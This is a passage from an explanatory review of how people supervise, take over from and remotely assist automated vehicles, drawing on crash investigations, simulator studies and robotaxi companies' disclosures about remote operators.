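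The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's oversight. A few months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one, removing the person who watched the vehicle's path on a laptop and recorded unusual events. A camera faced the driver, but managers checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. They had still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

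In Tempe, a detection display could have shown an object whose label kept changing for more than five seconds, a useful sign to an attentive supervisor that the software could not classify it consistently. But the driver was looking down for almost all of that time. Prompt reminders might have brought her eyes back to the road, as they did for the drivers on the Swedish track. Some of those drivers still crashed while watching the obstacle, so misplaced expectations need a different remedy from distraction.

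An independent safeguard would probably have helped more than any display. Uber disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with the emergency braking active and no response from the driver. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 16 km/h before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so real performance might have been worse.

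### Taking over from a car that is driving correctly

Supervisors can also trust a car too little. For *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?* (2024), Muslim, Abe and colleagues asked 23 researchers at the Japan Automobile Research Institute to ride in a simulated Level 3 car on a two-lane street. All had at least three years of research experience in fields such as automotive engineering and human factors. In each of 12 scenarios, the car had to use the oncoming lane to pass a stopped vehicle blocking its own lane.

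In one study, participants took over in 57 of 276 overtaking manoeuvres, although the car could handle every scenario. They did not know this, and the researchers had told them that the car would never issue a takeover request.

| Oncoming traffic | Participants took over |
|---|---|
| None | 8 of 92 |
| Nearby | 15 of 92 |
| Far away | 34 of 92 |

When an oncoming vehicle was far away, the automation planned to stop and wait for it to pass. Participants doubted that the car had detected the distant vehicle, and some complained that the display did not show oncoming traffic. More than half of all interventions came while the car was still approaching the obstruction, before participants could see that it would wait.

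These takeovers turned out to be unnecessary, but someone who cannot tell whether the car has detected an oncoming vehicle, and who expects no warning, has good reason to step in. A box around the distant vehicle could have shown that the car had detected it, and a planned path ending behind the obstruction could have shown that the car would stop there. The interventions also did little harm, since sideways acceleration stayed within normal levels when participants overtook manually.

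Such interventions are harder to judge on real roads. The eight professional assessors in Bazilinskyy and colleagues' study took over 43 times without a request. Some experimenters had deliberately let situations develop, for example by allowing a large gap to open in front of the car, so many of these takeovers may have been sensible.

Interrupting an emergency manoeuvre is more dangerous than taking over early. *Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles* (Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka, 2022) studied simulator drivers whose actions suspended the car's attempt to avoid a collision. When they intervened, the risk of a collision fell if no other vehicle was alongside but rose if there was one. The follow-up *Second Report* (Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka, 2023), on emergency steering, found that many drivers intervened, and that those who did so when the sideways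 control force was particularly high tended to increase the risk.

Homma and colleagues suggest that a car should sometimes block the driver's input, for instance when the driver steers towards an adjacent vehicle. This would prevent some crashes but also stop the supervisor from correcting a mistaken swerve by the car, and Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment produced both effects. Blocking only steering towards a vehicle that the car has clearly detected would be safer than blocking all steering during an emergency, but it could still prevent the driver from steering to safety if the detected vehicle did not exist.

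### When to reject the car's advice

Whether overruling a car is sensible depends on how often the car is right and how bad each kind of mistake would be. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* expresses this as a formula. The researchers asked 315 people to rate possible outcomes on a scale from −10 to 10. In one example, a car approaches a junction and advises the driver whether to avoid oncoming traffic.

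| Average rating | Avoiding is necessary | Avoiding is unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Driver does not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

Suppose the car advises that there is no need to avoid anything, and that its advice is right with probability p. The expected value of following it is

2.77p − 3.96(1 − p)

and the expected value of avoiding the traffic anyway is

0.25p + 5.57(1 − p)

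Following the advice is better only if p is above 0.79. If the car instead advises the driver to avoid the traffic, following it is better if p is above 0.21, by the same calculation. A driver should therefore require much stronger evidence for a reassurance such as "lane clear" than for a warning.

The researchers then told 54 participants that a simulated car was 60%, 90% or 99% accurate. Participants watched it drive on a monitor, heard its advice and pressed a key to choose whether to follow it. They followed the advice more often when the stated accuracy was higher, but always less often than that accuracy would suggest. On average, their choices were worth 15.4% less than the best possible ones. Based on the ratings, the best policy at 90% or 99% accuracy was to follow the advice every time, so participants rejected it too often.

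Time pressure made people's choices worse by the researchers' measure. In another group of 54 people given 90% accurate advice, the shortfall was 24.4% when they had 2.5 seconds to decide and 48.8% when they had half a second. People under pressure followed the advice more often in the collision task. When deciding whether to overtake or which route to take, they chose the cautious option more often.

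The researchers describe both tendencies as irrational, but their ratings do not support this for the collision task. If the best policy in that task is always to follow advice that is 90% accurate, then following it more often is an improvement. Participants also pressed keys instead of driving, and never learned the outcomes of their choices. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people adjust to a stated level of accuracy than that they can judge a real car's reliability under pressure.

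### Teaching drivers where the automation fails

Drivers may intervene better if they know which conditions a car cannot handle. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, taught 45 people aged 22 to 28 the limits of a simulated Level 3 car. It could not drive through bends with a radius below 230 metres or in fog with visibility below 40 metres. Everyone read a manual that stated these and other limits, then took 13 practice drives. In eight of them, the car reached a limit and issued a takeover request.

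One group heard only "Take over!" A second group also heard the trigger, as in "Sharp curve, take over!" A third group heard the trigger and, after switching the automation back on, a ten-second explanation that included the exact limit. The long message didn't interfere with the takeover because the driver had already dealt with the problem.

In the final drive, the car reached a sharp bend in clear weather but issued no takeover request. The automation then switched off, and a driver who still did nothing would hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later.

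| | Request only | Trigger named | Trigger named and reason explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score in a test of the limits, out of 13 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Took over before the automation switched off | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Crashed | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Drivers who were told the trigger learned something about the limits, but this barely changed what they did when the request failed. Those who also heard the reason usually acted before the automation switched off, and did not report a higher workload. They took over significantly earlier than drivers who heard only the request, but not significantly earlier than those who heard the request and the trigger (p = 0.07).

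The manual alone was evidently not enough, which agrees with the Swedish result that explicit instructions did not prevent crashes. Matsuo and colleagues' drivers encountered the car's limits repeatedly and heard an explanation each time, whereas the Swedish drivers were told about the limits beforehand and then watched the car perform perfectly for half an hour. Practice with failures may convince drivers, in a way a written warning cannot, that the car really will fail.

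The test was easy in some respects. The bend had the same radius as one participants had met in practice, and a road sign showed how sharp it was. Participants took the test in the same session as the practice, so it does not show whether they would remember the limits months later. Matsuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers soon forgot what they had learned about a system, so they propose explaining the reason for every takeover afterwards.

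This kind of training cannot prepare drivers for every failure. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 drivers to identify situations in which automation would predictably fail. The drivers changed where they looked as such a situation approached, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did for unpredictable failures, such as a mechanical fault or a software error. Drivers can learn to be careful in fog, but they have no similar cue when the software is about to fail to detect a motorcyclist on a clear day.

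### Displays that raise trust

Wang and colleagues found that drivers who could see the planned path trusted the car more, even though it failed repeatedly. In the Swedish results, every driver who crashed reported high trust, so a display that makes people more confident in the car could also make them wait longer to intervene when it fails.

A common reply is that high trust is safe if it matches the car's actual reliability. People can adjust their trust this way to some extent. They followed advice more often when they knew it was more accurate, and in Matsuo and colleagues' study, drivers who understood the car's limits stepped in when it reached one.

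However, trust that matches the car's average reliability can still lead to a crash. If a car avoids 999 of every 1,000 obstacles, a driver who expects it to avoid the next one is judging it accurately, but will hit the one it misses if they wait for the car to act. The formula for accepting advice has the same weakness, because under it a supervisor should accept every reassurance from a car that is more than 79% accurate. Supervisors need information about the current situation to tell whether the car will avoid a particular obstacle.

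A single trust rating at the end of a drive is a poor guide for designers. In Muslim and colleagues' experiment, average trust in automated vehicles rose from 3.69 to 4.56 over the session, although the participants had overridden about a fifth of the manoeuvres. Designers would learn more by comparing drivers' trust while the displayed plan is sound with their trust when it becomes dangerous, as the Australian photograph experiment did, and by measuring how soon drivers intervene. If a display raises trust only when the plan is sound, it may reduce needless takeovers without delaying necessary ones.

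Drivers may also trust the display itself too much. Someone who has seen thousands of correct paths may start to check the line on the windscreen instead of the road. They would then be slow to notice a failure that the line cannot show, such as brakes that do not respond.

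## Supervising vehicles from a control room

Most of the drivers described so far could feel the car brake, hear a horn and turn to look beside them. A supervisor in a control room knows only what the vehicle transmits. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, note that remote operators cannot feel the forces on the vehicle or hear its surroundings, and find it hard to judge speed and depth from video. This makes some errors harder to catch. In the earlier simulator test of needless braking, a few drivers did not realise they had to intervene until they felt the car slow down, a cue that a remote supervisor would not get.

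A 2024 analysis of operators' tasks by Parr, Harvey and colleagues divides remote operation into monitoring vehicles, helping passengers and emergency crews, instructing a vehicle that cannot proceed by itself (tele-assistance), and driving it remotely (tele-driving). One operator may look after several vehicles, and may go for long stretches without any of them needing help.

### How far a car travels during the delay

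In tele-driving, the car keeps moving while live video travels to the operator and commands travel back. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), a report on seven American companies, gives average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Motional's signals take 300 milliseconds to reach the operator and 80 to return. May Mobility's worst case is 500 milliseconds.

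In the earlier braking example, a driver in a car travelling at 20 metres a second must brake at 4 m/s² to stop in time if they start 50 metres from the obstacle, and at 6.7 m/s² if they start 30 metres from it. A remote driver with the same reactions starts braking later by the round-trip signal delay.

| Round-trip delay | Distance travelled meanwhile | Required deceleration instead of 4 m/s² | Required deceleration instead of 6.7 m/s² |
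|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s (150 ms each way) | 6 m | 4.5 m/s² | 8.3 m/s² |
| 0.5 s (250 ms each way) | 10 m | 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| 1 s (500 ms each way) | 20 m | 6.7 m/s² | 20 m/s² |

Waymo and May Mobility do not drive their cars remotely, so the table uses only their network delays. A half-second delay matters little if the operator reacts early, but if an emergency stop is already late, the delay will probably cause a crash. Steering errors leave even less time. In the earlier lane-change example, the car hit the motorcyclist 1.73 seconds after it began to steer, and a half-second delay would leave the operator 1.23 seconds to notice, decide and act. The Office of Senator Markey cites research suggesting that even a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous.

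An operator who is not already watching has to open the video and work out what is happening. This takes far longer than the network delay, and the vehicle travels another 20 metres each second. Parr and colleagues think an operator is unlikely to understand a collision and change anything meaningful in the first moments after it.

A tele-assistance instruction such as "pass on the left" may stay valid for several seconds, so a half-second delay hardly matters as long as the vehicle checks the road again before acting. The disadvantage of tele-assistance, as Parr and colleagues note, is that the operator cannot react immediately, so some situations may still call for direct control. But delay harms direct control most in an emergency, so the vehicle has to avoid the collision or stop by itself. A safe stop then gives the operator time to understand the scene.

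### What a remote driver sees

Even at low speed and with almost no delay, tele-driving is difficult for beginners. In *Revisiting Direct Control*, Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026) had 18 people drive a real car-sized vehicle around an obstacle course in a car park, using a radio controller and a screen. Most were students, and 13 had little or no experience of remote operation. On each lap they had to park between cones, make a tight turn, steer through a chicane and stop at a line.

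Each participant drove one lap with each of three views. The camera view showed video from the front and sides. The lidar view showed the surroundings from above as a cloud of points measured by a laser scanner. The combined view put the front video next to an overhead lidar picture.

| Average | Camera | Lidar | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (0 to 100, higher is better) | 64.7 | 51.1 | 77.9 |
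| Workload (0 to 100, lower is better) | 42.7 | 48.0 | 34.6 |
| Lap time | 149 s | 168 s | 144 s |
| Collisions with obstacles | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from the stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |

The participants clearly preferred the combined view, and all three differences in usability were significant. The evidence that it helped them drive is much weaker. In their abstract, Kuczma and colleagues credit the combined view with shorter times and lower workload than both of the others, but their results show significant improvements only over lidar alone. Collisions did not differ significantly between the views, so the conclusion that the combined view "maximizes safety margins" goes beyond the data. The researchers also removed about 7% of the measurements as outliers to keep extreme manoeuvres from distorting the averages, but those manoeuvres may be the most important ones in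 a test of safety.

Kuczma and colleagues present their result as a challenge to an online experiment by Boker and Lanir, in which a bird's-eye view sometimes made important features harder to spot. The two findings are compatible because Boker and Lanir's 150 participants watched without driving, and because the view that did best in the car park kept the ordinary video on the screen. A lidar view from above, without video, came last on every measure except stopping distance.

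The operators sat in the same car park as the vehicle, and the video link added at most 25 milliseconds of delay, although nobody measured the total. They still hit more than one obstacle per lap with every view. All three views included a line predicting the vehicle's path from its steering angle, so the experiment does not show the line's effect.

### Guiding a vehicle by command

Tener and Lanir designed an interface for tele-assistance, in which the operator picks commands from a touch screen. In their earlier study, *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), 17 experienced operators watched simulations of difficult situations and suggested commands to resolve them, such as "continue" or "bypass".

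The new interface shows the vehicle from behind, with a short menu of commands that suit the situation and a longer menu of all the others. A red circle marks whatever is blocking the road. A line shows the vehicle's planned path and lengthens as the vehicle speeds up. A label shows whether the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver is in control. Operators can also draw a route on a map, or select an object and tell the vehicle what it is.

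Tener and Lanir tested a prototype of 175 linked screens with 14 people. Twelve had long experience of operating unmanned ground vehicles, and two had helped develop such systems. In sessions of about 90 minutes, the participants worked through a police roadblock, a merge into heavy traffic and an obstacle in the road. Usability averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), almost exactly the benchmark from 21 earlier studies. Information quality scored worst, at 3.5 against a benchmark of 3.0, but with only 14 people that gap could be due to chance.

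All but one of the participants thought commands were a realistic and desirable way to control a vehicle. Four of them said this depended on the situation, and one estimated that commands would work in seven cases out of ten. At the busy junction, four participants wanted a steering wheel and pedals instead. One said that if a motorcycle entered the junction, she would want to swerve at once and be able to change her mind. Delay makes that kind of manoeuvre unreliable.

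Some of the commands were ambiguous. Five participants wanted "Progress Slowly" refined, and one of them asked whether the vehicle would slide forward and stop or move a fixed distance and stop. An operator who does not know how far a command will move the vehicle cannot tell when it has gone too far. A participant suggested drawing the distance on the video, which would let the operator check the planned path. The video is the right place for the drawing because three participants said the video held their attention so strongly that they might miss a warning at the edge of the screen.

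Participants clicked through still images, with no live traffic and no delay, and nobody used a steering wheel for comparison. The study therefore shows that experienced operators accept the idea, but it does not show that commands are faster or safer than driving. Tener and Lanir doubt that commands will always save time, because the operator may have to watch until the vehicle finishes the manoeuvre.

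### What robotaxi companies let their staff do

Companies that run driverless vehicles have mostly chosen tele-assistance. In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how their remote staff work. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied that Aurora's specialists can only give its driverless trucks information or advice, and that a truck follows a suggestion only if it can do so safely. The letters from the other companies except Tesla, from February and March 2026, describe similar rules.

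| Company | What remote staff may do | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give advice when a truck asks | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve one the vehicle proposes | None |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | None |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | None |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | None, but specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road |
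| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, move the car a short distance | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) |

Waymo's tool for moving a car off a fast road drives it at 2 mph with the steering held at fixed angles, and as of February the company had never used it outside training. According to one passage of Tesla's letter, its operators may take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less; according to another, the car must be stationary. Limiting speed makes delay much less dangerous, because at 16 km/h a car covers about 2.2 metres in half a second, compared with 10 metres in the braking example.

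The letters give little information about how many vehicles each person covers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which works out to one agent for every 43 vehicles. The company treats its actual ratio as confidential. Each agent presumably covers fewer cars on the road, since some of the fleet will be charging or parked. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for every hour an agent was on duty.

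According to the Office of Senator Markey, none of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff help, and the rate cannot be calculated from the staffing figures. If each request took an agent half a minute, Waymo's staff could be answering one every three miles or one every 300. Even a count of requests would not show how much the cars depend on people, because, according to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. On 31 March, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) announced that the senator had asked the US road safety regulator to investigate and was preparing legislation on delay, operators' qualifications and reporting.

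Waymo's agents do not look after particular cars. After each request they return to a common pool, and a simple calculation shows why this is efficient. Suppose each car asks for help once an hour and each request takes a minute on average. An agent with a fixed group of 43 cars would be busy for a share ρ of the time, where ρ = 43/60 = 0.72. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of

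ρ / (1 − ρ) × 1 minute = 2.5 minutes

If 70 agents share the requests from all 3,000 cars, fewer than one request in a hundred has to wait. The advantage disappears when many cars need help at once, for example when a power cut puts out the traffic lights across a city. Pooling also means the agent who answers has probably seen none of that car's journey.

### Joining a vehicle with no history

A remote operator may have been watching a vehicle in a different city a few seconds before taking over, and so may lack the context a driver gets from sitting in the car. The vehicle therefore has to send the operator the reason it stopped, its proposed next action and how long it can wait.

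Operators who know why a vehicle stopped know where to look. In Tener and Lanir's interface, a red circle marks the obstacle, and a bar at the top shows the speed limit and the road signs the vehicle has already passed. One participant particularly valued the signs because operators arrive without any context. This design depends on the vehicle usually being able to identify why it stopped. If it can't, the short menu may offer the wrong commands, and the operator has to diagnose the problem from the video. Displaying "reason unknown" would then be more useful than displaying a confident guess.

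When a vehicle proposes a plan along with its request for help, the operator can also check how the vehicle has interpreted the scene. Motional's letter describes a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends the operator the context and a proposed plan. The operator can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. If the plan would take the car through something it has misinterpreted, the operator can see the mistake before the car moves. Because the car is stopped, the operator doesn't face the time pressure of checking a planned-path display at speed.

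In their letters, the companies say least about how long a vehicle can wait, yet this determines how carefully the operator can look. In the Japanese lane-change experiment, distracted drivers needed between 20 and 55 seconds to get ready, and a remote operator who joins without context may need as long. A car can wait that long at the kerb but not in a motorway lane. A useful message might read, "Stopped behind a broken-down lorry. Plan: pass on the left across the solid line. Safe to wait, traffic building up behind." It should also state what the vehicle will do if nobody answers. Aurora's trucks, for example, would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway.

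The companies all say that their vehicles reject dangerous advice. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had spotted a cyclist about to cross. But the Office of Senator Markey cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. It is not clear whether the agent misjudged the scene or saw an outdated picture.

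A vehicle's sensors can confirm whether a path is clear, whatever the operator says, but the vehicle may have no independent way to check an operator's answer about whether a traffic rule applies. Tener and Lanir suggest that operators should be able to overrule a vehicle's logical constraints, such as a solid line, but not its detection of a physical obstacle. That would free many stuck vehicles, but it would also let a vehicle act on a wrong answer about a school bus. When a vehicle asks about a traffic rule, it should send the evidence with the question, such as an enlarged picture of the stop sign.

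### Watching several vehicles at once

An agent who only answers requests cannot catch a silent failure, because the vehicle does not detect that it needs help, so somebody would have to watch the vehicles. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) tested this job with 24 participants, who each monitored simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles for 15 minutes at a time. The vehicles appeared side by side on a large screen as videos of driving around Coventry. Participants had to identify stuck vehicles and pass them to an imaginary colleague.

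The vehicles often stopped for ordinary reasons, such as traffic lights. About once every ten minutes, each vehicle made a longer stop that was meant to prompt a call for help. With nine vehicles, one of these stops came roughly every 67 seconds. Next to each video, participants saw a message such as "Stopped In Congestion" and a stopwatch that ran while the vehicle was stationary. A coloured border was green when all was well, amber once the vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds, and red when the vehicle could not determine whether it would be able to move.

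In each trial, Bogg and Birrell removed the amber alert from one vehicle's last stop. They expected participants to miss more of the vehicles that needed help. Instead, participants intervened more often without the alert, both when help was needed (p = 0.004) and when it was not (p = 0.002). The researchers conclude that the alert reassured participants that the vehicle was aware of its situation, which reduced their urge to act.

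Another possible explanation is that participants called for help because the display seemed faulty. They had learned that green meant the vehicle was moving, so if the border stayed green while the stopwatch kept running, the two signals contradicted each other and calling for help was sensible. The evidence is also limited, because each participant saw only two needed and two needless stops without the alert, always at the end of a vehicle's video.

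The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (correlation 0.83). Stops for passengers to get in or out lasted 45 seconds on average and accounted for 54% of all needless interventions. Participants could not see whether anyone was boarding, and one said they began to suspect a malfunction as time passed without an update. A message such as "passenger loading luggage" would probably prevent many of these interventions.

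The vehicle's own message had the strongest effect. Participants helped 92% of the time when the vehicle requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. The second figure includes both vehicles that were fine and vehicles that were stuck but had not requested help, so it is not a rate of missed failures. Still, it suggests that people watching several screens mostly follow the vehicles' messages. Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle confirm when it is performing as expected and send no message when it is uncertain. This would help only if the vehicle can distinguish the two states, because a vehicle with an undetected failure would keep confirming that it was performing as expected.

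Fifteen-minute trials with frequent stops also provide little evidence about quiet shifts, when attention may lapse as it did in Tempe. To manage this risk, Aurora gives its specialists breaks during their 12-hour shifts, May Mobility gives its staff ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, and Tesla uses software to detect inattentive operators. Waymo does not ask anyone to watch continuously, so it depends on its cars to detect when they are in difficulty.

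### Experience and patience

How long a supervisor should wait for a stopped vehicle to recover on its own depends partly on how well the supervisor knows the vehicle. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics and five were experienced. They saw the robot's camera images, a map and its planned route, and could intervene once in each tunnel by setting a point for it to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much more of the tunnel the robot explored.

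Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups, though one felt afterwards that they had waited too long. Even so, the robot did not cover a significantly larger area after a novice's intervention than when left alone, whereas the other two groups improved on its performance. Experienced operators pointed the robot away from the obstacle, while less experienced ones often sent it on a detour or, in one tunnel, into the narrow passage where it would get stuck.

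Confidence was a poor guide to skill. On a scale of 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence at 7.0, experienced operators at 6.8 and the middle group at 4.2, although the middle group did better than the novices. A control room that assigns its hardest cases to the most confident staff could therefore give those cases to novices.

These differences are less certain than the reported p-values suggest. Only five people were experienced, and the analysis appears to treat each person's four interventions as coming from four different people. A robot stuck in a tunnel can wait without endangering anyone, so the benefit of patience applies to a car that has stopped safely but not to one still moving.

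In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It ran into no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose to go back down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, even though the map showed the robot's planned route. Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help, but nothing would have prompted a request here, because the robot was moving normally and following its plan.

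## Intervening by command and allowing for a late response

A driver who takes over has to steer, control the speed and watch the traffic, even if the car has made only one mistake. If the software wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will step into the road, the rest of its driving may be sound, and correcting that prediction would be enough. Remote assistants already work this way when they respond to a request from a stopped robotaxi. Someone inside a moving car could do the same, provided the car stays safe until they respond.

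### Dismissing a false alarm

When recognition software is unsure about an object, the car must either risk braking needlessly or risk missing a real danger. In *Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction*, Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2023) set a simulated car to assume danger and let the operator dismiss false alarms. They chose this arrangement because people are bad at noticing what software has missed, and because a car that assumes danger stays safe if the operator does nothing.

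Eighteen licensed drivers played Tetris on a phone while the car drove through a city at 40 to 50 km/h. After 90 to 120 seconds, an alarm indicated that the car could not reliably predict what a pedestrian at the roadside would do. Some of these pedestrians were about to cross, while others were standing beside a parked vehicle, using a phone or facing away from the road. The car treated them all as about to cross. Six seconds after the alarm, about 50 metres from the pedestrian, it began to brake at 2.5 m/s² to stop ten metres short. If the pedestrian was only standing there, the participant was supposed to keep the car moving.

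Each participant tried four ways of doing this. In two, they pressed the accelerator to override the braking, one with a screen and one without. The screen showed the view ahead, boxes around road users and the place where the car planned to stop. In the other two, which also used the screen, they changed the car's prediction to "not crossing", either by pressing a button on the steering wheel or by touching the pedestrian on the screen, and left the speed to the car.

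| | Pedal | Pedal and screen | Button and screen | Touchscreen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outcomes | 89% | 87% | 79% | 91% |
| Stopped for a pedestrian who was only standing | 7 of 53 | 10 of 57 | 14 of 53 | 5 of 53 |
| Did not stop for a pedestrian who was crossing | 4 of 54 | 6 of 54 | 8 of 53 | 4 of 53 |
| Variation in speed when passing a standing pedestrian | 8.8 km/h | 8.7 km/h | 8.7 km/h | 7.1 km/h |

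In Kuribayashi and colleagues' study, the touchscreen had only one more correct trial than the plain pedal (97 out of 106, against 96 out of 107), and the button was the least accurate method. Their abstract nevertheless says that their interface made intervention more accurate than the pedal did. There is better evidence for steadier control, since speed varied significantly less with the touchscreen than with any other method. But it varied as much with the button as with the pedal, so correcting the prediction does not in itself make the ride smoother.

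The researchers suspect that the screen divided people's attention. Participants using the pedal did slightly worse when they also had the screen, and those using the button had to look in one place and act in another. Touching the pedestrian on the screen put the information and the control together. This explanation is plausible, but the difference between the pedal with and without the screen was not significant, and participants said that the screen helped them. They also preferred the button to the touchscreen, although they made about twice as many mistakes with the button.

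The most serious mistakes were dismissals of real dangers. Participants using the touchscreen let the car continue past four of the 53 pedestrians who were about to cross, although it would have stopped for all 53 if the participants had done nothing. Suppose a car meets 1,000 pedestrians whose intentions are unclear, of whom 50 intend to cross. At the touchscreen's error rates, operators would prevent about 860 needless stops, but the car would fail to yield to about four people. Operators might dismiss more real dangers if they had become used to pedestrians who do not cross.

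At 50 km/h, the alarm came when the car was about 130 metres from the pedestrian. Kuribayashi and colleagues intended a separate short-range system to brake for anyone the operator had wrongly dismissed, but they did not build it for the experiment. Without that system, the operator makes the car more efficient but less safe. The system would also need to work well, because some participants found the pedestrians' intentions hard to judge.

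The simulator gave the car the position of every pedestrian, so the car never missed one. A real car can request input only about pedestrians it has detected, so this interface does not help with silent failures in which the software misses a pedestrian.

### Choosing a manoeuvre

In Conduct-by-Wire, a German concept, the driver selects manoeuvres such as lane changes throughout the drive, and the car steers and brakes. Walch, Sieber and colleagues, in *Towards Cooperative Driving*, asked drivers to choose a manoeuvre only when the car could not resolve a situation itself. In their example, a stationary car blocks the lane, and the software may register only an object that is not moving, while a person can see whether it is a breakdown, an accident or bad parking.

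The 32 participants watched film trailers while a simulated car drove along a country road at 80 km/h. When the car was 200 metres from a broken-down vehicle, it announced an unidentified obstacle and began slowing to 40 km/h. Four seconds later it proposed turning off the road before the obstacle and, in some trials, also offered to pass on the left. Participants could accept a proposal by touch or speech, or ask for control. If they did nothing, the car stopped behind the obstacle.

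On average, they took 10.3 seconds to choose by touch and 11.2 by speech. The announcement took another four seconds, so they answered 14 or 15 seconds after the first warning. At 80 km/h the car would have reached the obstacle in nine seconds, so they had time to answer only because it slowed down. Walch and colleagues put the time budget at 18 seconds, which is how long the car would take to cover the whole 200 metres at 40 km/h. If it braked to that speed at 3 m/s², the true budget was nearer 16 seconds.

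Participants accepted a proposal in 238 of the 256 trials in which it was feasible. In another 128 trials, a sign closed the turning and participants should have taken control, but they accepted a proposal in 19 of these trials. Three of the ten participants who did so said afterwards that they had misread the sign. Many participants said they had assessed the situation before choosing, but this evidently did not always prevent mistakes. A proposal can make an option look permissible, so Walch and colleagues suggest the car should highlight relevant road signs when it asks for help.

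Simple commands can be much quicker. In another simulator experiment, 11 people did a memory task until roadworks closed their lane. They could order a lane change (a tactical-level input) by touchscreen, hand gesture or a movable grip. On average, they entered the command 4.3 seconds after the car's request. In an ordinary takeover, they first turned the steering wheel after 6.3 seconds. All but one preferred giving commands.

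Those two times end at different points, because the car still has to start the manoeuvre after receiving a command. Each person also did only one trial of each kind. The 4.3 seconds is probably so much shorter than Walch and colleagues' result because the roadworks left one obvious answer, while their participants had to understand a question and compare the options.

A driver who gives a manoeuvre command does not have to steer but still has to check the traffic, for example to make sure that nothing is coming before choosing "pass on the left". Kuribayashi and colleagues therefore prefer to ask the operator to judge only one pedestrian. Their approach suits a car that can check the rest of the scene itself. If the car cannot see oncoming traffic over a hill, it has to ask about more than the stationary vehicle in front of it.

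### Telling the car what another driver will do

People can also correct a car's prediction before the car detects a reason to request help. For example, if a lorry is in a lane that is about to end, software that uses only positions and speeds may predict that the lorry will carry straight on, while a person can see that it will have to move over.

In *Hybrid Eyes* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2022), a driver who expected a lorry to change lanes could tell the car by looking at the lorry and tapping the steering wheel twice. An eye tracker identified the vehicle, and the car then planned for the lorry to change lanes. In an earlier version, drivers confirmed their choice by speech. They found it easy to point out hazards this way, but speaking could take too long when the car was closing quickly on another vehicle.

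Fifteen people took three motorway drives of about 12 minutes in a simulator and could use this form of input only in the second. The car ran driving software that its developers had already used on public motorways. With the drivers' input, it came within two seconds of the vehicle ahead 4.8 times on average, against 7.0 without. The total time spent that close fell from 25 to 20 seconds. Ratings of trust and of the overall experience did not change significantly.

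Only 49% of the inputs changed what the car did. Sometimes no change was necessary, but the software also ignored vehicles more than 100 metres away and did not predict lane changes where the road markings forbade them. Nine participants found it annoying or confusing when the car did not react. This is also a safety problem, because the driver cannot tell whether the car has calculated that there is enough room or has disregarded the input. The screen turned the selected vehicle red to confirm that the car had received the input, but it did not show what the car would do in response. With a short reply such as "too far away", the driver would know to keep watching.

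Marking a vehicle usually makes the car more cautious, so a mistaken input should do less harm than wrongly dismissing a pedestrian. It can still do some harm, because the car sometimes responded to a marking by changing lanes at once. Five participants disliked such sudden reactions. The method selects the detected vehicle closest to the driver's line of sight, so a driver looking at a motorcyclist the software has missed would select nothing or the wrong vehicle.

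### Interventions that end by themselves

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that designers should make it possible to correct an automated system without shutting it down. Herrmann defines an intervention as a temporary change, after which the automation resumes its normal behaviour. This differs from an emergency stop, which ends the process and may require an awkward restart, and from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently.

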